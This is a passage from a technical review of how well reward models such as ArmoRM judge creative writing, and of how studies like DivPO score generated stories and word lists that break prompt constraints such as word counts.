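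Fein and colleagues also ran their best model on the five datasets that Chakrabarty and colleagues had assembled:

| Dataset | What it compares | WQRM | LitBench model | Skywork 8B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI texts | 99.8% | 50.2% | 90.3% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI stories | 80.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 85.4% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and expert edits | 72.6% | 47.8% | 54.2% | 41.4% |
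| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3% | 66.8% | 34.0% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts, judged by a crowd | 51.0% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |

The LitBench model does no better than chance on most of these datasets, and does well only when people wrote both texts, as in its training data. The WQRM is nearly perfect on Synthetic Mirror, but that dataset only requires telling human writing from AI writing, and a commercial AI detector scored 100% on it. Without Synthetic Mirror, the WQRM's average falls to 67.9%, not far above o3's 63.5%. On LM Arena, where AI models wrote both texts, the WQRM performs at chance.

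### ArmoRM on stories

At least one study has tested ArmoRM directly on fiction. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,133 prompts with four stories each, in which a reward model has to give the best story the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Model | Best story found |
|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen, trained by Xia and colleagues | 75.0% |
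| GPT-4o as a judge | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM | 49.7% |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 32.7% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 31.0% |
| WQRM | 24.0% |

ArmoRM did far better than the other existing reward models, including several that rank above it on general leaderboards. It gave the best of four stories the highest score about half the time. The Bradley-Terry model can convert this into a rough equivalent for tests that use pairs. If ArmoRM scored the other three stories equally, its odds of choosing the best story over any one of them would be about 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy on pairs. The same calculation gives 59% for the larger Skywork model.

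These figures probably overstate how well ArmoRM agrees with people, because people did not make all the judgements from scratch. For 624 of the prompts, language models wrote all four stories and four other language models scored them. Annotators ranked the stories themselves only in the 230 cases where those scores differed widely. In the rest, they checked the ranking based on the models' scores and kept it when they could not decide. ArmoRM learned many of its ratings from GPT-4, so it may favour the same kinds of stories as the language models that did the scoring. For the other 509 prompts, the best story was human-written, and Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse on these.

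The reward models also differed in how much sentence length varied in the stories they chose, measured by kurtosis, which is higher when a text has more very short or very long sentences. The benchmark's best stories averaged 0.90, and ArmoRM's choices averaged 0.69, the lowest of the six reward models compared. ArmoRM may therefore give higher scores to evenly paced prose, a common fault in AI writing.

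ArmoRM agrees with people less often outside fiction. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) compared reward models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. On difficult prompts, ArmoRM agreed with 60.6% of the votes, a naive baseline based on verbosity with 59.8%, and the best reward model with 66.6%. Few of these prompts are likely to be creative, but the results make it harder to believe that ArmoRM would reach 75% on stories if ordinary readers supplied all the labels.

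### Newer reward models and judges

Progress since these tests has been uneven. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported scores for six open reward models, which ranged from 57.4% to 69.8% on LitBench and from 52.8% to 59.2% on the LM Arena writing pairs. UltraRM-13B scored highest of the six on LitBench but lowest on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models. UniRRM-14B led on RM-Bench with 82.7% but reached only 63.1% on LitBench. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model judges stories well.

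Li and colleagues also trained generative reward models using written human critiques. Their method penalises correct verdicts reached for reasons the human critics would not recognise. The larger of their two models reached 69.6% on LitBench and 65.2% on the LM Arena pairs, the latter well above the WQRM's 51.0%. *UniCreative* (2026) reports the best LitBench result in these studies, 80.7%, for a generative reward model that critiques two texts side by side.

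Prompted judges have improved less than one might expect. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% and the best judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 63.9%. Adding a list of criteria to the prompt raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2% but made almost no difference to most of the others. Stronger models released since then may do better.

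Part of the problem was the order of the texts. Chen and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order swapped. GPT-5.2 chose the text in the same position both times on 46% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 62%. A judge that does this is right once and wrong once, so those pairs pull its accuracy towards 50%. On the 100 pairs where DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a consistent verdict, its overall score implies that it was right 72 times. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.2 is 55%. So DeepSeek-V4-Flash seems better at judging these texts than its overall score suggests, while GPT-5.2 seems to do little better than chance even when it is consistent. ArmoRM scores each text separately, so it cannot have this bias.

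### How much readers agree with each other

A reward model can't fairly be expected to agree with readers who disagree among themselves, but the benchmark papers give little information about how much readers agree. Ying and colleagues measured agreement during training but did not publish the figure. They also required two of three annotators to agree, but when three people choose between two texts, at least two always agree unless someone calls a tie. The 66% in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is agreement between writers and a reward model, not among the writers.

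Other studies give figures, which vary widely. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human annotators agreed with each other 91.6% of the time on 100 samples, and an LLM judge agreed with the human labels 89.9% of the time. The human annotators agreed more about quality than about diversity. This is evidence that people can agree about stories, but a raw percentage can be high simply because most stories get the same label. If two annotators each approve 95% of stories at random, they will agree on more than 90% of them on average.

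Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The TTCW tests are questions that experts answer about a story's creativity, and *CreativityPrism* (2025) keeps only those with a kappa of at least 0.4. It also drops two other kinds of question, one of them about story writing, because annotators found them too subjective to judge. According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), experts agree moderately on individual TTCW tests and strongly on the total. This fits an older finding in psychology, which Fein and colleagues cite, that expert readers rank creative prose and poetry in much the same order.

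Some apparent disagreement between readers comes only from differences in strictness. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) analyses 7,455 judgements by 26 annotators on whether wording was "pragmatic", a separate question from whether it was creative. The variance between annotators, which measures how readily each person says yes, was about six times the variance between the source passages. A strict reader and a generous one can still rank two stories in the same order, which is a good reason to ask readers to compare stories instead of scoring them.

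### Poor taste or no shared taste

Ying and colleagues conclude that general reward models mainly learned to detect errors. The models' training pairs often contain a wrong, unsafe or clumsy reply, and learning to detect these achieves most of the possible reduction in loss. When both texts are competent, the model has little basis for choosing between them. The Skywork model scored 93% on RewardBench but only 60.5% on writing quality, which fits this explanation well.

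Alternatively, readers may differ so much that no score could do much better. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on subjective everyday tasks. Their accuracies ranged only from 60.0% to 68.7%, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. The paper connects this apparent limit to earlier findings that human labellers agree only 70 to 80% of the time, and argues for reward models that adapt to each user.

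A little arithmetic shows how such a limit works. Suppose that 75% of readers prefer story A to story B. A perfect score would favour A and would match a randomly chosen reader 75% of the time. Two randomly chosen readers would agree less often than that:

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

A reward model can therefore agree with readers more often than they agree with each other. If the label is the majority vote of three readers, the limit rises again:

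0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

This kind of disagreement probably explains why so few results go above 80%, but it cannot explain accuracies in the low 50s, because other models do much better on the same pairs. One generative model matches 81.8% of the English labels in WritingPreferenceBench, so the labels contain a pattern that the standard reward models mostly miss. The same is true of LitBench, where small models trained on the right data beat every off-the-shelf judge that Fein and colleagues tried.

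Still, the pattern may hold only for a particular group of readers, so a claim that a reward model agrees with people about creative writing is incomplete unless it specifies which people. Reddit users vote for stories with jokes and twists, while expert editors cut clichés and needless explanation. The LitBench model performed at chance on most of the expert datasets, and the WQRM performed at chance on Xia and colleagues' stories. The kind of text could explain some of this, but probably not all of it. The WQRM was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, and those stories average about 3,000.

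Evidence suggests that ArmoRM judges stories better than chance, but probably much worse than a reward model trained for the purpose. How much this matters depends on the kind of errors it makes. If it ranked 60% of pairs correctly and its errors were random, a comparison of two systems over a thousand prompts would still nearly always favour the one that wrote better stories. But scoring more stories would not remove a consistent bias toward even sentence lengths.

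## Creative-generation studies that use ArmoRM, and how they treat broken rules

Researchers who use ArmoRM on creative tasks often have to score answers that break a rule in the prompt. Three studies, two of them by overlapping teams at Meta, handle these answers differently. Some of their main results would look different under another study's method.

### How Diverse Preference Optimization chooses its pairs

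Preference training makes language models give much the same answer every time, and Lanchantin and colleagues wanted to fix this. When asked for a random character, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct picks the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning does nothing to prevent this, because if two answers share the top score, a model that always gives the first one earns as much reward as a model that alternates between them.

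Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

This β is the strength of the penalty, not ArmoRM's scaling factor. When it is small, similar rewards lead to very different probabilities. At a β of 0.01, an answer that scores 0.16 gains about seven times as much probability as one that scores 0.14, though few readers would notice the difference in quality.

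Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the loss of ordinary DPO and changes only the pairs:

1. The language model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores each one.
2. Responses near the top of the score range become candidates for the preferred response, and those near the bottom become candidates for the rejected one. A setting called ρ fixes how much of the range each group covers.
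3. The rarest of the top group becomes the preferred response, and the most common of the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

Suppose the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 0.3. Responses that score 0.17 or higher are then candidates for the preferred response, and those that score 0.13 or lower are candidates for the rejected one. With ρ at 0, DivPO picks the same pairs as best-versus-worst DPO. With ρ at 0.5, every response belongs to one of the two groups, so a response's score matters only for which half of the range it falls in.

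Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of rarity. The first was how improbable a response was under the model that wrote it, and the second was how rarely its words appeared in the other responses. For the third, they asked the much larger Llama 3.1-405B to pick the most unusual response.

### Personas: averaging over valid outputs only

Each model generated 10,000 outputs for the persona task, which asks for a character as a JSON object. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the ArmoRM scores over the valid objects only and reported the percentage of valid objects in a separate column.

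It is easy to work out what the averages would have been if every invalid output had scored zero. Suppose k of n responses obey the rule. Only those k contribute to the total, so:

zeroed mean = (total score of the k responses) / n = (k / n) × (total score of the k responses / k)

The first factor is the compliance rate, and the second is the average score of the compliant responses. A zeroed mean is therefore always the product of the two. The fourth column below applies this to some of the models:

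| Model | Mean ArmoRM score of valid outputs | Valid JSON | Mean with invalid outputs at zero | Unique attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.141 | 45.51% | 0.064 | 24.07% |
| GPT-4o | 0.140 | 100.00% | 0.140 | 1.22% |
| Online DPO | 0.139 | 99.99% | 0.139 | 8.54% |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 0.141 | 99.80% | 0.141 | 54.14% |

"Online" means that the model generated new responses throughout training. Llama scores very slightly higher than GPT-4o when only valid responses are averaged, but GPT-4o scores more than twice as high when invalid responses count as zero. Both comparisons are accurate, though someone who needs 10,000 usable characters would want to know that Llama fails more than half the time.

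The last column also depends on how many outputs are valid. It divides the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid objects, then averages the three results. Repeats become more common as a sample grows, so a model with only 4,551 valid objects has an advantage over one with 10,000. Llama's 24.07% is therefore probably too high, and DivPO's improvement over it somewhat larger than it looks. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the gap between online DivPO and online DPO in percentage points. Online DivPO's share of unique attributes was more than six times that of online DPO.

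Training for this task also addressed broken rules. Lanchantin and colleagues normally drew both the preferred and the rejected response from the valid outputs, so these pairs trained the model only on rarity. To stop the format from deteriorating, they added pairs that set a random valid output against a random invalid one. They did not use ArmoRM to choose either kind of pair.

### Five-word lists: zeroing the broken ones

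The word-list task relied on ArmoRM much more. Llama 3.1-405B generated 6,000 story titles, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Llama 3.1-8B wrote 100 lists for every training title, and ArmoRM's scores determined which lists entered the training pairs. In the test, each model wrote 16 lists per title. ArmoRM scored these too, and Lanchantin and colleagues then changed the score to zero for any list with the wrong number of words.

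| Model | Mean score, broken lists at zero | Win rate against Llama | Different words in 16 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1178 | – | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1766 | 87.2% | 29.9 |
| DPO | 0.1759 | 83.5% | 31.1 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.1716 | 84.1% | 34.3 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% | 54.3 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 0.1446 | 39.7% | 72.1 |

The DivPO rows are for the version that measures rarity by probability. The count of different words uses only the first five words of each list, so the maximum is 80. A nine-word list gets a zero for quality, but its first five words still count toward the model's diversity.

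### How much of the 39.6% is better writing

Lanchantin and colleagues describe the rise from 0.1178 for Llama to 0.1645 for DivPO at ρ = 0.3 as a 39.6% increase in quality. Both numbers are means that count noncompliant lists as zero, so each is the compliance rate multiplied by the average score of the compliant lists. The study gives no compliance rates for this task. The whole gain could come from better words, if both models complied equally often, or from obeying the word count more often, if their compliant lists scored equally well. In the second case, Llama would have complied 72% as often as DivPO.

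The study's other results suggest that compliance accounts for most of the increase. The ten models' averages ranged from 0.134 to 0.142 on valid personas and from 0.153 to 0.164 on full stories, where no scores were set to zero either. The best average was therefore only 6 or 7% above the worst in each case. Even if scores for compliant word lists differed by 7%, the compliance rate would still have to rise by about 30% to explain the total increase.

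This estimate is rough. A name, a city and a job can't vary much in quality, though five words for a story may vary more. ArmoRM averages can also move a lot when a model's text deteriorates. In an experiment on general prompts, one DivPO model with an extreme setting fell to 0.124, while most others scored around 0.18. But Llama's full stories averaged 0.161, close to the other models' averages, so there is little reason to think its word lists were terrible.

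In the bottom row of the table, DivPO at ρ = 0.5 has a clearly higher average than Llama but wins only 39.7% of comparisons with it. DivPO must therefore win by large margins and lose by small ones, and the zeros are the obvious source of the large margins. As an invented example, if Llama obeyed the word count 70% of the time with an average score of 0.168, and DivPO obeyed it 95% of the time with an average of 0.152, the zeroed means would be 0.118 and 0.144, almost exactly the published ones. DivPO would win the 28.5% of comparisons in which only its list had five words. To reach 39.7% overall, it would need to win only about one in six of the comparisons in which both lists had five words.

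Ties may explain part of the low win rate, because two lists that break the rules both score zero. But DivPO at this setting quite possibly writes worse words than Llama and has a higher average because more of its lists have the right number of words.

### Whether the training pairs included broken lists

Lanchantin and colleagues mention the zeroing only for evaluation. If they trained on ArmoRM's unaltered scores, a nine-word list could have become the preferred response in a pair. It could also have become a training target for the supervised baseline, which learned from the top-scoring list for each title.

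DivPO would have made this more likely. In the persona task, Lanchantin and colleagues divided each response's log probability by its length before comparing responses. For the word lists, they used the total log probability of all the tokens, which falls with every additional word. If each word had a probability of 0.1, a five-word list would have a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a nine-word list 1 in a billion. The longer list would count as much rarer, so it would be more likely to be selected.

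But the models don't seem to have learned to write longer lists. Ordinary DPO raised the zeroed mean from 0.1178 to 0.1759, so its lists must have obeyed the count more often, scored much higher, or both. Perhaps Lanchantin and colleagues also used zeroing when they built the pairs. Nearly every set of 100 lists would include some with the wrong number of words, and these would become the rejected responses, so almost every pair would train the model to get the count right. Alternatively, ArmoRM may give lower scores to some of the answers that break the rule for other reasons, such as a chatty introduction before the list, even if the count itself doesn't affect its scores. Compliance rates before and after training would show whether the models learned to obey the count, but not how they learned it.

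### Full stories and an outside judge

Lanchantin and colleagues also used the five-word lists as seeds for one-paragraph stories. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the stories, 16 for each title, from a prompt that required the listed words. The prompt given to ArmoRM specified only a one-paragraph story with the given title.

This makes sense because ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt, so it would otherwise score stories with different seed words under different weights. But a story that left out all five required words would not be penalized, and the study does not separately measure how often this happened.

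The stories differed much less than the lists. Those based on DivPO's lists at ρ = 0.3 contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and scored 0.1600, compared with 0.1638 for DPO's. The 74.6% increase in story diversity cited in the abstract comes from the five-word lists, not the stories.

In all these creative experiments, ArmoRM was the only measure of quality. For the word lists, it had also chosen the training pairs, so a high score afterwards partly means that the models had learned to produce what ArmoRM scores highly. A separate experiment with 10,000 general prompts provides a better check, because ArmoRM again chose the pairs but GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. After an adjustment for length, Llama won 23.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, DPO won 41.3%, and DivPO at ρ = 0.4 won 42.3% with 46% more distinct words than DPO. DivPO's gain of about one point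 over DPO is smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points on each model's win rate, which suggests that DivPO added variety without losing quality. However, most of those prompts were not creative, and none of the judging concerned a word count.

### Stories in which every sentence begins with "Ab"

A few months earlier, several of the same researchers had compared stories first by whether they followed the rule and only then by the quality of the prose. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) studied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of each next word is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable word. They gave Llama 3.0-8B-Instruct a small additional network that chooses a temperature for every token, and trained only that network.

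Their hardest test asked for a creative and coherent story in which every sentence begins with a word starting with "Ab". A model should do well if it uses a low temperature at the start of each sentence and a higher one afterwards. The trained network did roughly that, with an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest.

To build the training pairs, Dhuliawala and colleagues generated 16 stories for each title and ranked them by ArmoRM score. They chose the story with the highest share of "Ab" sentences from the top four as the preferred response, and the story with the lowest share from the bottom four as the rejected one. A perfectly compliant story therefore could not become the preferred response if its ArmoRM score placed it below the top four.

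The evaluation reversed this order. The story with the higher share of "Ab" sentences won regardless of quality, and ArmoRM was used only to break ties. In those cases, its prompt asked for a creative and coherent story with the same title but left out the "Ab" rule.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared compliance and ArmoRM scores separately. These are the adaptive model's win rates against the same model at some of the fixed temperatures:

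| Fixed temperature | Win rate on the "Ab" rule | Win rate on ArmoRM score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.95% | 52.55% | 51.75% |
| 0.4 | 58.05% | 48.25% | 53.15% |
| 0.8 | 77.85% | 36.45% | 57.15% |
| 1.0 | 87.80% | 31.50% | 59.65% |

They conclude that the adaptive model always beats a fixed temperature, which is true for the rule and for the average. Judged only by ArmoRM's score for the story, however, it beat a temperature of 0 and lost to all five higher settings. It lost more than two-thirds of the comparisons against a temperature of 1.0.

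Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the low ArmoRM win rates to the adaptive model's better compliance, and this seems right. A story that keeps opening its sentences with "Above" and "Abruptly" sounds strange, and the prompt given to ArmoRM left out the rule that required it. Removing the rule prevents ArmoRM from rewarding compliance that the program has already counted, but stories may then lose points for following the rule. A human reader who knew the rule might be more forgiving, or even impressed.

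Very small differences can also decide a win under this rule. In the example that Dhuliawala and colleagues print, "The Village of the Blindfolded", seven of the ten sentences begin with an "Ab" word. The others begin with "Around", "Amidst" and "And". If another system's story had eight, it would win without ArmoRM scoring either story. Still, counting the share of compliant sentences is much more informative here than a pass or fail mark. Lanchantin and colleagues' zeroing rule would give this story the same score as one that ignored the instruction completely.

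### Length control in "Diverse, not Short"

Deshpande and colleagues also noted that many measures of diversity favour short texts, so a method that selects diverse stories may just be selecting short ones. ArmoRM would make this worse, because its scores on their stories correlated negatively with length.

They had Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B write stories of about five sentences that had to include three given words. A second prompt then told the model to rewrite its story with a new plot, new characters and a different opening, in exactly as many words as the first draft. This produced 200,000 pairs of drafts per model. A pair was eligible for training if it passed four tests:

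- The second draft's ArmoRM score was at least the median of all first drafts.
- Its ArmoRM score was higher than that of its own first draft.
- Its entropy, the measure of diversity here, was also higher.
- The two drafts differed by no more than five words in length.

The 3,000 eligible pairs with the largest gain in entropy became the DPO training set, with the second draft as the preferred response.

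ArmoRM scored both drafts against the original prompt, which did not mention a word count, and a program compared their lengths. Deshpande and colleagues wanted the lengths to match exactly, but small models rarely managed this, so they allowed a difference of up to five words. That is sensible for a numerical rule when nothing depends on the exact number. They were less careful with the three required words, which none of the four tests checks for. If a draft omitted one, only ArmoRM's score could keep it out of the training set.

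When Deshpande and colleagues applied their version of DivPO to the same drafts, the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. With their own filter, the difference was about one word. However, their version of DivPO measured rarity by entropy, while Lanchantin and colleagues used log probability. A total log probability would tend to favour longer stories, so the direction of the length bias depends on the measure of rarity. A preference for shorter stories could not have shown up in the five-word task, because all its valid answers have the same number of words.

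The effect on ArmoRM's scores was mixed. These are the averages over 70 test stories per model:

| Base model | Before training | DivPO | Diverse, not Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.1451 | 0.1495 | 0.1405 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.1435 | 0.1441 | 0.1464 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.1571 | 0.1589 | 0.1590 |

Deshpande and colleagues write that for Llama only their own method exceeded the untrained model, but their published averages show the opposite. To compare each story only with others of the same length, they also grouped a reference set of 800,000 stories by word count, divided each group into ten equal bands by score, and gave each new story the number of its band. By this measure, their method slightly lowered the quality of OLMo-2-7B's stories and DivPO slightly raised it, which reverses the order in the table.

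The reversal is surprising. Their method made stories longer, and ArmoRM tended to score longer stories lower, so correcting for length should have helped the method. The differences are probably mostly noise. With 70 stories per model and standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.003 between two averages.

The human evaluation doesn't settle the matter, because the four people who compared pairs of stories were told to ignore correctness, relevance and fluency. They usually found the stories from the new method more diverse.

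Deshpande and colleagues also tested a filter that takes less compute, replacing ArmoRM with the Maas index, a formula based on a text's total number of words and its number of different words. The index's correlation with ArmoRM's score was only 0.24, so it accounts for less than 6% of the variation in that score. Even so, OLMo-2-7B's average ArmoRM score was almost the same with either filter, 0.1462 with the Maas index and 0.1464 with ArmoRM. Llama's average was lower with the Maas filter, at 0.1369. Lower values of the index mean a more varied vocabulary, so the positive correlation suggests that ArmoRM has a slight tendency to give higher scores to stories with a less varied one.

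### Partial credit for a near miss

Zeroing gives no credit for a near miss. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, used a gentler rule when they compared language models on requests for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words. They multiplied each story's quality score by a length factor:

length factor = min(LR, 1/LR)

LR is the number of words in the story divided by the number requested. The factor is 1 for a story of exactly the right length and falls as the story gets shorter or longer than that. For a request of 500 words, the factor is 0.99 for a story of 503 words, 0.5 for 250 or 1,000 words, and 0.1 for 5,000 words.

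The quality score came from an LLM judge with a detailed rubric, but the same length factor would work with ArmoRM. The factor changed how the models compared. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, kept up its quality on long requests only by writing a smaller and smaller share of the requested length, which the factor penalises.

Multiplying a score by a penalty factor lowers it only if the score is positive. The rubric of Rajendhran and colleagues subtracts points for faults, so a bad story can score −20, and halving that for the wrong length would raise it to −10. They therefore converted the scores to a scale from 0 (the rubric's lowest possible score) to 100 (its highest) before applying the penalty.

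The conversion also increases the effect of a missed length. The rubric allows scores from −159 to 108, so if the scale uses those limits, a story with 40 points gets 74.5 and a much better one with 70 points gets 85.8. The better story then loses its advantage if it is about 13% too short, whereas on the original scale it could have been over 40% too short. The penalty for a missed length therefore depends on where the quality scale puts zero, which is easy to choose without noticing.

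Multiplying scores can also reverse a ranking in practice. Rajendhran and colleagues report separate quality and length scores for LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, along with overall scores that are close to the product of the two. One model scored 97.6 for quality and 75.5 for length, and another scored 85.3 and 91.5. The second had the higher overall score, 77.8 against 73.4, despite its noticeably lower quality score.

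### Two invented systems under different rules

Suppose two systems each write 100 stories, and every prompt asks for exactly 100 words. System A writes better stories but misses the word count more often. ArmoRM gives each of its stories 0.160, and sixty have exactly 100 words while forty have 110. System B's stories each score 0.140, and ninety have exactly 100 words while ten have 200.

| Way of scoring | System A | System B | Better system |
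|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, ignoring the rule | 0.160 | 0.140 | A |
| Mean score of compliant stories only | 0.160 | 0.140 | A |
| Compliance rate | 60% | 90% | B |
| Mean score, broken stories at zero | 0.096 | 0.126 | B |
| Mean score after the length factor | 0.154 | 0.133 | A |
| Win rate, compliance first and score second | 64% | 36% | A |
| Share of stories that comply and score at least 0.13 | 60% | 90% | B |
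| Share of stories that comply and score at least 0.15 | 60% | 0% | A |

System B benefits from zeroing because the systems' compliance rates differ much more than their scores do. This will be common with ArmoRM because its averages are so close together. One system can easily follow a rule twice as often as another, but its ArmoRM average will rarely be twice as high. The zeroed mean then mostly measures compliance, even if it is labeled as quality.

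System A wins even when compliance comes first because the win rate counts how often a system's story wins, not by how much. The table pairs stories from the two systems at random. Both stories comply in 54% of the pairs, and A wins all of these on quality. A wins another 6% because only its story complies, and 4% because neither complies and its story scores higher. B's wins over stories that break the rules count no more than A's wins over stories that are slightly worse written. Ranking whole systems by their compliance rates first would put B ahead.

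The result of zeroing also depends on where the quality scale starts. Subtracting 0.12 from every ArmoRM score would not change the gap between any two compliant stories. But A's stories would then score 0.04 and B's 0.02 before zeroing, and the means after zeroing would be 0.024 and 0.018, so System A would win. Nothing in ArmoRM's training makes a score of zero correspond to a worthless story, so there is no strong reason to prefer the original scale to the shifted one.

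The last two rows of the table count a story only if it follows the rules and is good enough. This avoids the problem of the scale, but someone has to choose the pass mark, and moving it from 0.13 to 0.15 changes the winner. The pass mark would be easier to defend if it were based on human judgments, for example the lowest score at which most readers would call a story acceptable.

The right penalty depends on what the stories are for. Zeroing suits a magazine page with room for exactly 100 words, and the length factor suits an editor who can quickly cut ten words. A published comparison usually has both kinds of reader and serves them best with two columns, one for the compliance rate and one for the average score of the compliant stories. Readers can multiply the two to get the zeroed mean, but they can't recover either column from the zeroed mean alone.

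Averaging only over compliant stories means that each system is judged on a different set of prompts. A system that follows the rule only on easy prompts may look better than one that also follows it on hard ones. Comparing the two systems only on prompts where both followed the rule would correct for this. The number of such prompts should appear next to the result, since it may be small.

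## How often reward models miss a broken rule

Setting scores to zero by hand is only necessary if ArmoRM doesn't mark down responses that break rules. Lanchantin and colleagues saw it fail to do so with word counts, and several benchmarks measure how often reward models make this kind of mistake. For each one, researchers collect responses to the same prompt, some known to follow its rules and some known to break them, and check which the reward model scores higher.

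The two responses in each comparison need to be alike except that one breaks a rule. Otherwise, a reward model can score the compliant response higher just because it is better written, or detect the broken rule and still score the compliant response lower because it is worse written. The four benchmarks in this section therefore compare only responses from the same language model, which keeps the quality of the writing fairly even. On such pairs, a reward model that took no account of the rules would score the compliant response higher about half the time.

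### A test with 444 pairs

Peng and colleagues built IFBench to test whether reward models notice broken rules. Pyatkin and colleagues gave the same name to a separate benchmark of 58 new constraint types, which tests whether language models obey rules.

Peng and colleagues started with 500 short requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o added three to five constraints to each, on content, style, length, keywords or format, written as a sentence or two. The researchers then removed requests that contradicted themselves, leaving 444. GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each, and an automatic check selected one that met every constraint and one that did not.

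The table shows how often each model preferred the compliant response, grouped by how many constraints the other response broke. The last column averages the three groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

| Model | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133 pairs) | One broken (264 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 78.7% | 69.2% | 59.8% | 65% |
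| InternLM2, 20 billion | 74.5% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 63% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% | 63% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 61% |
| o3-mini as a judge | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% | 70% |

A list with nine words instead of five breaks one constraint, so the column for one broken constraint is the most relevant to the word-list task. ArmoRM chose wrongly in about 40% of those pairs. Random guessing on 264 pairs would score between 44% and 56% about 95 times in 100, so ArmoRM did better than chance, but the 70-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o may not have. The larger reward models did better than ArmoRM only when the other response broke several constraints, and the evidence for that is weak because the 27-billion-parameter model's 15-point lead comes from seven pairs.

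ArmoRM's accuracy of 59.5% has two possible explanations. It might detect the broken constraint in 19% of the pairs and choose at random in the other 81%, which would make it right 19% + 40.5% of the time. Or it might lower the score for every broken constraint, but by so little that other differences between the responses often outweigh the penalty.

ArmoRM's scores respond to broken rules, but weakly. ArmoRM preferred the compliant response by odds of about 1.5 to 1 when the other response broke one constraint, 2 to 1 when it broke two, and 2.6 to 1 when it broke three or more. Each broken constraint therefore seems to raise the odds by a third to a half.

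Wrong labels could also explain some of the low accuracy, but not all of it. They would pull every model's result towards 50%, yet one system in the same study, which writes and runs a program for each hard constraint, reached 78.0% on the pairs with one broken constraint.

### Rules that a program can check

Peng and colleagues' constraints include tone and subject matter, so their results do not isolate hard constraints. One part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), isolates them by using the prompts and checking program of IFEval. Four language models each wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and IFEval's program marked every response as right or wrong. The researchers discarded prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. This left 512 sets of responses, and from each they drew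 five pairs with one right and one wrong response.

ArmoRM preferred the right response in 58% of these pairs. The best reward model, InternLM2-7B, did so in 64%, a 340-billion-parameter Nvidia model in 63%, and the naive verbosity baseline in 52%. On pairs built the same way from mathematics problems, ArmoRM was right 71% of the time, so it detects wrong mathematical answers more reliably than broken rules.

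Frick and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of up to 32 responses, and reported the highest share of compliant choices it reached for any number of responses. That share was 60.1% for ArmoRM and 53.9% for the verbosity baseline. Choosing from a single response is equivalent to random selection, and the baseline's highest share takes that case into account, so random selection complied at most about 53.9% of the time. IFEval's own program would have scored 100% when choosing among all 32 responses, because Frick and colleagues kept only prompts with at least one compliant response. ArmoRM therefore improved on random selection by at least six points, out of a possible 46 or more.

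Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is reasonable for mathematics, but when a prompt bans commas, many readers would prefer a fine poem with one comma to a dull poem with none. A reward model that scores low on this test is bad at checking rules, but it may still judge poems well.

### One compliant answer among four

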